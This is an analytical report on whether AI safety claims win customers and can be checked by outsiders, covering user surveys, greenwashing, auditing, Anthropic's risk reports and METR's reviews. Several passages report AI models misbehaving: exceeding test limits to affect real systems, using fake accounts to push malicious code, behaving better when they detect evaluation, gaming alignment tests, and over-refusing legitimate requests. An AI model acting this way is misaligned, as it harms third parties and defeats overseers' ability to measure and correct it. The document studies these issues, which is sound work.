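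### What users would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is the most detailed survey of AI users since the dispute. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users by age and education. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of them, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Among people who use AI to write code, ChatGPT's share was 39 per cent and Claude's was 33 per cent.

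People who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher by 59 to 41 per cent, and they preferred it to Gemini by 66 to 34. But only 41 per cent of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Among non-users, the figures were 54 per cent for ChatGPT and 60 for Gemini. The survey took place less than four months after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was widely reported. If safety differentiation worked mainly through reputation, Claude should have been the assistant that people trusted before they tried it. As Zou notes, the survey doesn't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it choose it.

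Zou also gave people six choices, each between two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether staff could read the user's conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. This let Zou estimate how much each feature mattered. People were 11.6 percentage points more likely to pick a plan if staff could not read their conversations, and about 1 point less likely for each extra dollar a month, so they valued that privacy at a little over $11 a month.

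| Feature of the plan | Value per month | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | | 38% |

People said they would pay $15.24 to keep reviewers away from their most private conversations and $9.45 for ordinary ones, but the coffee research gives reason not to take such answers at face value. The calculation also leaves out the occasions when people chose neither plan, so the figures describe only people who would buy one of them. Although more than 80 per cent of the sample said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves,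 and knowledge predicted such steps better than concern did. This gives some support to the idea that buyers would reward good practice if they could see it.

Advertising offers a small test of whether a company will give up something users dislike when a rival does without it. Users told Zou they would pay over $6 a month to avoid sponsored answers, and Anthropic had spent heavily on telling them that Claude had no advertising. Yet according to 吳, tracked spending on advertisements in ChatGPT rose 165 per cent in the third quarter, when the app also became the world's highest earner. Buyers could see the difference and many disliked the advertisements, but OpenAI kept them, presumably because they brought in more money than they drove away.

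Privacy is the only kind of safety that Zou's experiment covers. The imaginary plans did not differ in their protection against bioweapons, or in whether the model had passed a test of obeying a command to stop. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2025) registers a larger experiment with the same gap, in which about 5,000 participants make ten choices each. It varies the type of provider, the assistant's performance, the conditions of access and the price, but lists no safety feature. So researchers have estimated what people would pay to keep strangers out of their chats, but they can't use these experiments to estimate what people would pay to prevent a catastrophe. An experiment could easily include an independent safety grade among the features, and the results would be useful even if people exaggerated how much they would pay for it.

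### How easily users switch

A safer developer can put pressure on its rivals only if their customers can leave, and AI users can leave very easily. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82 per cent used at least two and 53 per cent at least three. Of 45 Claude users, 14 had switched from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT.

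These were enthusiasts, and the general public is more settled. Zou found that although four in five users had tried a second assistant, only about 43 per cent deliberately used different ones for different tasks. Someone who uses several assistants can also start paying for Claude without giving up ChatGPT, so Anthropic can gain a customer without OpenAI losing one. Users who can easily switch to a safer model can also easily leave it when it refuses a request.

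When Awan and colleagues asked what had led people to each assistant, Claude's users gave the highest scores to how well it suited their work (3.84 out of 5) and the quality of its answers (3.80), while ChatGPT's users scored its design highest. Safety was not among the nine reasons listed. The nearest was agreement with the assistant's policy on censorship and content, which measures something closer to the opposite of safety. In the open-ended answers, the most common complaint, mentioned by 22 per cent, was that assistants make things up, which is a demand for reliability rather than for the protection of other people.

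### Business customers

Anthropic makes much of its money from businesses, and its success with them is the best commercial evidence for the strategy. In November 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who decide on AI purchases at American companies. It estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on language models, up from 12 per cent in 2023, as reported in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 per cent over the same period, according to Alberto. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its figures should be read with some caution, but Anthropic's revenue shows that businesses were buying a great deal from it.

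The survey shows where buyers spent their money but not why, though the breakdown suggests that programming was a major reason. Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending on AI for coding at 54 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for OpenAI. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, attributes Anthropic's strong position to its programming tool, Claude Code, and to how deeply customers have built it into their software development. Claude also solved 69.2 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

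Coding's share of the growth is harder to estimate. PitchBook puts Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion, about an eighth of the $20 billion a year that Alberto reports for all of Anthropic in early March. Coding's true share must be much larger, since other software firms pay to use Claude inside their own programming tools. The timing also counts against safety as the main cause of the growth. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses by November 2025, three months before the Pentagon dispute made its principles widely known.

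Sales in 2026 also seem to have followed the quality of the models. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). In the third quarter it took in $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. These figures imply that sales had grown by nearly 150 per cent in the second quarter, so growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to customers disliking several new Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed people, though slower summer business may have contributed. This is one commentator's explanation, but it fits customers choosing the most capable model better than it fits customers staying loyal to the most careful developer.

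Capability and safety overlap in this market, so the evidence is less damaging to Anthropic's case than it first appears. A company that lets an AI agent change its software wants one that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files. Those traits make the agent both a better programmer and safer in the everyday sense. Some of the apparent demand for coding ability may therefore be demand for reliability, and Tsoy's model of competing businesses predicts that they will pay for an AI model that causes fewer accidents. But these customers can judge reliability from their own results, without relying on Anthropic's reputation.

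A safety brand may matter more when something goes wrong. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that a developer could lose its business customers' trust if AI agents with access to real systems make mistakes, and said that safety was central to Anthropic's brand. A company that has promised more safety than its rivals could lose more from the same accident. That would give Anthropic a commercial reason to stay careful, but it might also deter other developers from making the same promise.

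### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Some customers would pay to have safeguards removed. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, excessive restriction was the second most common complaint, raised in 15 per cent of the answers about frustrations. People described assistants that refused legitimate requests or blocked creative writing, and they complained disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude. Grok was the only assistant whose users, 26 in this survey, rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it.

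Awan and colleagues see a direct trade-off between the two leading complaints, since tighter filters might reduce invented answers but increase refusals. That trade-off seems doubtful for the most serious dangers. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't stop a model from inventing a court case, so a developer can make its model both more truthful and less restrictive. Such a model would please most customers but also give more help to the rare customer who wants to build a weapon.

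Customers notice filters mainly when the filters make mistakes. Suppose that one in every 100,000 questions about biology comes from somebody planning an attack, and that a filter wrongly blocks one honest question in 200. It will block about 500 honest questions for each attacker's question it stops. The users who asked those questions will notice, while the people the filter may have protected never find out. These numbers are invented, but whenever attackers are very rare, most of the people blocked by even an accurate filter will be innocent. That would explain why biologists joke about Anthropic's filters, as Amodei says they do, and why a rival's sales staff would bring them up. Nobody has published figures on how many customers Anthropic has lost this way.

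Retaining user data helps a developer spot misuse, but it also puts customers off. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention in Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the reasons for the weak third quarter. Ordinary users may feel much the same. In Zou's experiment, they were willing to pay more to avoid human review than for anything else on offer.

Demand for looser rules is limited too. Grok, a less restricted assistant, increased its share of the American market for AI apps from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent in the year to January 2026, by Alberto's figures. A fifth of the users in Zou's survey had tried it in the past month, but fewer than 2 per cent used it as their main assistant. This suggests that a permissive content policy, like a safe one, isn't enough to win customers from a product that works better.

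The Pentagon, the customer with the most power to punish restrictions, dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its terms, and the president told every other federal agency to do the same. This showed other suppliers that they could lose government business over a safety limit. But the Pentagon then accepted limits from OpenAI that Altman described as equivalent, and later agreed to stricter wording. Even a customer that demands fewer restrictions may accept some if every capable supplier insists on them, but it has less reason to do so if one of them doesn't.

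## Can outsiders check whether a safety claim is true?

Buyers, job applicants and governments that want to choose the safest AI model have to know which one it is. If a good description of a developer's safety is enough to win them over, rivals will copy the description. Firms in other industries have made environmental claims for decades, and researchers have learned a good deal about why such claims mislead and what makes checks on them effective.

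### How greenwashing works

In *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (2011), Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano describe a greenwashing firm as one whose environmental performance is poor but which talks as if it were good. They put much of the blame on weak regulation. American authorities rarely punished misleading green claims, so a firm that felt pressure to look cleaner could respond with advertising alone. Some of that pressure comes from rivals, since a firm may worry about falling behind when its competitors make green claims. An AI developer that leads on safety could set off a similar race, in which competitors improve their marketing and little else.

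Firms can greenwash without lying. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as disclosing good results without fully disclosing the bad ones. Suppose one developer's model passes 14 of 20 safety tests and another's passes 8. If each developer publishes only five passes, their records will be accurate but look identical.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm chooses which environmental results to publish, and activists sometimes investigate and punish firms that publicise their successes and hide their failures. More pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it also leads some firms to publish less, since a firm that shares no good news can avoid the charge of hiding bad news. Critics of AI developers face the same trade-off, because if they attack only the companies that admit to problems, the others will learn to keep quiet.

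Volkswagen went much further than selective disclosure. It sold its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel," and the Jetta TDI won Green Car of the Year for 2009. The cars passed the official emissions test, which is done on rollers in a laboratory. But software in the engine computer detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

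Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015 after they threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Outsiders could discover the problem without the company's cooperation because anyone could obtain a car and measure its exhaust.

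### When the firm pays its auditor

Most outsiders can't run their own tests, so they depend on auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

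Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years on a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in this group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

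Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The old system therefore failed mainly because of its incentives, not because its staff were dishonest or incompetent.

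Duflo and colleagues introduced several changes together, so they can't say exactly how much each one contributed. The regulator could also close factories, which gave owners a reason to care what the auditor wrote. Honest audits might change a company's behavior much less if nobody can punish it.

### What outsiders can check about AI

Some claims about AI safety are easy to check. Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and compare it with the previous version. Outsiders can also repeat many tests of what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, independently estimates how long a programming task each new Claude model can complete.

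Resistance to misuse is harder to establish, because outside tests can disprove it but can't prove it. If a hundred outsiders fail to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the next one may still succeed. Even a good filter gives no protection where the developer has failed to apply it. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers, the AI filters that screen conversations, had left a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders who test a product for a few weeks could easily miss a gap like that.

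Nobody can yet check whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developer and users intend. One difficulty is that showing misbehaviour is rare takes far more tests than showing it happens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network while the model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Those runs were enough to show a problem, but if all 43 had gone well, the true rate of such behaviour could still have been almost 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show with the same confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs, testers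 would need about three million runs without misbehaviour.

The other difficulty is that models may detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Volkswagen's software did this in emissions tests, but a model could do it without anyone programming it to. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in one run out of 100. If it detects 95 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in one run out of 2,000 and underestimate the real rate by a factor of 20. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

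In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Customers know less about the incident than Anthropic and AISI do, so they can't settle the question either.

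Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize that they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, was about the same issue. Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal workings, as Anthropic does, but nobody has shown that these methods would catch a model that was hiding its aims.

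### When a safety score measures something else

Even a test that a model doesn't recognise may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of ability into a single measure of capability, then compared it with the models' scores on popular safety tests. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability.

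A developer could therefore train a larger model, report that its safety score had risen, and call this progress in safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing. The word now covers any practice that makes an AI developer look safer than the facts support. The finding didn't apply to every test. More capable models were more dangerous on one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons.

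A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because customers benefit from fewer false answers whatever the reason for the improvement. But customers already pay for capability, so a safety test that mainly measures capability adds no new pressure on rivals.

Many of the same researchers published an improved test of honesty, called MASK, in 2025. It establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model will contradict that belief under pressure, which separates lying from ignorance. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. MASK measures honesty separately from capability, but a developer can still train its models to do well on a known test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the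 models to game them.

### Grading the developers

Several groups compare developers on safety. The best known comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against uncontrolled development of powerful AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded eight developers from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on plans for preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

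The order of the grades fits Anthropic's claim to lead on safety, but the small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would give a customer little reason to switch. Not all studies put Anthropic first. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

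At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. In 2025 another study, by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks published after the summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so every developer could have improved a great deal by copying the others.

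All three studies rely mainly on what companies disclose. A zero for the security of model weights may mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security and withholds the details to protect against theft. A company can also raise its score by writing better disclosures. The Dow Jones Sustainability Indices ranked Volkswagen as the world's most sustainable carmaker in September 2015, days before the diesel scandal broke. Graders can learn from documents whether a developer has made a promise and whether the promise is specific, but they need access to the company to check whether the developer is keeping it.

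### Risk reports under the RSP

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives outsiders some access to its risk assessments. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the earlier commitment to pause but introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports describe what its models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much danger remains. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

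| Version | In force from | Main changes to risk reports and their review |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces risk reports and outside review of them |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Revises the threshold for automated research, and how Anthropic uses staff feedback on reports |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets Anthropic's trust demand an outside review, and requires its approval of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
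| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires disclosure of every redaction, and limits who must receive the complete report |

The public doesn't see the complete reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to redact material to obey the law or to protect public safety, privacy or business secrets. Anthropic must mark each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Until July, Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular security clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions.

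Outside reviewers receive nearly everything, apart from passages that the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and on whether the redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

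Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it has to consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no Anthropic shares and elect a majority of the board. The reviewing organisation and its reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. The policy also says reviewers' income shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earned 90 per cent of its income from AI developers.

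An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. That threshold is crossed when AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it, and its executives, board or trust judge whether the redactions are heavy enough to require a review.

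Anthropic has also changed the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, Anthropic clarified in the policy that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but the overall pace is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. But the change settles a doubtful case in favour of not requiring a review, and the company made it while its research was speeding up.

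The policy also provides for an outside party to check each year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures work. Responsible Care's audits had the same limit, and researchers could not detect any effect of those audits on pollution.

The reports have nevertheless contained much bad news. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." Besides the gap in the classifiers, it disclosed that unrestricted agents had once had unmonitored access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic could have withheld this, so publishing it is some evidence that the company doesn't disclose only its successes.

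### What METR found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. One review, published in May (METR, 2026), examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low largely because of its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated an important field.

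In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered a more serious question, whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had claimed that this risk was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, not because its safeguards or alignment training would have prevented it.

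That reasoning offers little reassurance about future models, since a model that is safe only because it is weak becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

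The October review has its own limits. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any passage, though it did neither.

METR examined automated research again in November, with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

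In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But although the statement was true, it leaves readers with the wrong impression on a question where a factor of two matters to the company's own policy.

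Members of the public can't judge METR's conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable safety reason, since a faster race is more dangerous, but a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. The problem will get worse if the safety leader is also ahead in capability, because it will then have more secrets worth protecting.

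In May, October and November, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but criticised the evidence or the wording. A customer who hears only that independent experts agree with Anthropic will miss the criticisms, which are more important than the agreement.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six people from METR can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company has given them computers and a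 place to work.

Outside scrutiny has already helped uncover an incident that Anthropic had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. In August, while preparing records for METR to review, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

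Outsiders can also correct a company's first account. Anthropic told Congress that incidents like these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the models to the internet, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz notes that the company later retreated from this claim and that Amodei has accepted it could have handled the matter better. In September, Anthropic's own researchers judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

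*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

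Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the criticism of its independence is less convincing given what METR has published since. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have called its report far from adequate, or told the public that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. Still, METR's candour depends on the character of the people involved, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that relying on that is unwise.

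| | Gujarat under the new system | Outside review of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Researchers, at random | Anthropic, with its trust's approval |
| Who pays | A common pool, at a fixed fee | No common pool; METR has relied on donations |
| Who checks the checker | Engineers who repeat some measurements | Nobody, as a matter of routine |
| Who acts on a bad result | The state regulator | Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP |

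Payment is a smaller worry with METR than it was in Gujarat, because METR has traditionally not charged the companies it evaluates, though they have given it free use of their models. Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to sell services based on Claude, so Accenture gains when customers trust Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to survive without that income, but payment was a worry in Gujarat even though an auditor there could have survived losing one factory as a client.

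Under the new arrangement, METR decides what to publish about risk, and Anthropic has no veto over its analysis. Anthropic can still redact information that isn't public, but METR may then disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. The new terms still depend on Anthropic continuing to honour them, although a company that markets itself on safety would do some damage to its reputation if it publicly dismissed its evaluators.

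Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies don't yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, as scientists do. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, much as the engineers who repeated the measurements did in Gujarat. Companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

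Publishing more detail would also help rivals follow the leader. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies read competitors' reports to learn how they train and monitor their models, but find too little practical detail. Sharing it privately between competitors is legally and socially difficult. The November redactions show that Anthropic is far from doing what Cotra recommends, at least on research that could speed up other developers.

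Others are trying to turn AI auditing into a profession with common standards. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 paper on responsible AI development with Askell and Hadfield, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The institute doesn't carry out audits, but it has proposed four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a brief check that relies on the company's word from an audit designed to expose deliberate deception. Without such a scale, a developer can call either one an independent review.

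Random assignment of evaluators would be hard to copy in AI for now, because few organisations can assess a frontier model. A shared fund would be easier to set up. Each developer could contribute according to its size, and a body that none of them controlled could hire the evaluators. Insurers fund car crash tests in a similar way, but they have a financial reason to do so because they pay claims when people crash. No group that would bear the losses from an AI catastrophe has taken on the same role.

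Buyers would also need results they could compare across developers. The closest thing so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let the same evaluator assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that year promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But both schemes are voluntary, and developers with more to hide have more reason to stay out.

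## Have AI developers adopted each other's safety practices?

Outsiders can't yet measure how safe a frontier developer is, but they can often see when one developer adopts another's safety practice. Developers have done this several times since 2023, though their versions have often been weaker than the originals. In late 2026, Anthropic sometimes copied other developers.

| Practice | Who began it | Who followed | How the copy compares |
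|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8, Meta after 17 | Mostly weaker, especially on who checks compliance |
| Filters against bioweapons | OpenAI and Anthropic, spring 2025 | xAI, by August 2025 | Hard to compare from outside |
| Holding back a model that is good at hacking | Anthropic, February to June 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Apparently weeks, not months |
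| Delaying training for safety reasons | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, by late November | Too little public detail |
| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Anthropic after 12 days | About equal |

### Safety frameworks

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, and that many modelled theirs on it. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed much of the idea behind the RSP, advised Anthropic, and urged other developers to write similar policies.

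Before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Its own list of good practices began with "responsible capability scaling." OpenAI said in October that it was working on such a policy and published a first version in December. OpenAI may have started this work before it saw Anthropic's policy.

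Governments more clearly influenced the companies that published frameworks later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set, which is close to the RSP's original promise to pause. Google DeepMind had published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published a framework or a draft in February 2025.

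The deadline easily explains why six companies acted in the same month, which competition with Anthropic does not obviously explain. But Anthropic had already shown that a leading developer could publish what the governments were asking for, and the promise the governments obtained looked much like the RSP. Anthropic and METR seem to have influenced the content of what the later companies wrote, although the summits determined the timing.

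| Developer | First framework | Main rule for dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Keep existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish regular risk reports; no promise to pause since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No release at the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at "Critical," safeguards during development too |
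| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Tighter security and limits on deployment when a model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Meta | February 2025 | No release of a model that poses "high" risk; stop development at "critical" |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, complete in August | Numerical limits on test results |

The table describes Meta's first version and xAI's version of August 2025. xAI had promised to finish its draft within three months, but took six. One of xAI's limits was that a model should lie less than half the time on the honesty test MASK. This rule is more precise than most in the industry, but very lenient.

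OpenAI's thresholds are stricter as written. However, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff only recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell are also responsible for selling it. Anthropic's leaders have a similar conflict of interest.

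*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of 12 frameworks, shows which parts the followers left out. Anthropic scored highest, while the median company scored 18 per cent. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20 per cent, while a company that combined its peers' best practices would have scored 75 per cent. Only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

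A company can copy a rule about audits from a competitor's website without solving any scientific problem, so ignorance doesn't explain why most companies left such rules out. They seem more likely to have been reluctant to give anyone inside the company the power to say no. The gap was only 11 points in risk analysis, where the science is immature, because even the best answers were poor.

### Filters against bioweapons

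Copying a safety filter takes more resources than copying a document. In April 2025, OpenAI added a monitor to its o3 and o4-mini models that blocked dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy required for a model that might help someone make such weapons. In July, OpenAI said that its ChatGPT agent had reached the "High" threshold in biology, and added further safeguards.

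These dates are too close together to show that either company copied the other. Their models were becoming useful to would-be attackers at about the same time, and both companies had frameworks that called for safeguards when that happened. Any credit Anthropic deserves for OpenAI's filters is mostly for helping to make such frameworks normal two years earlier.

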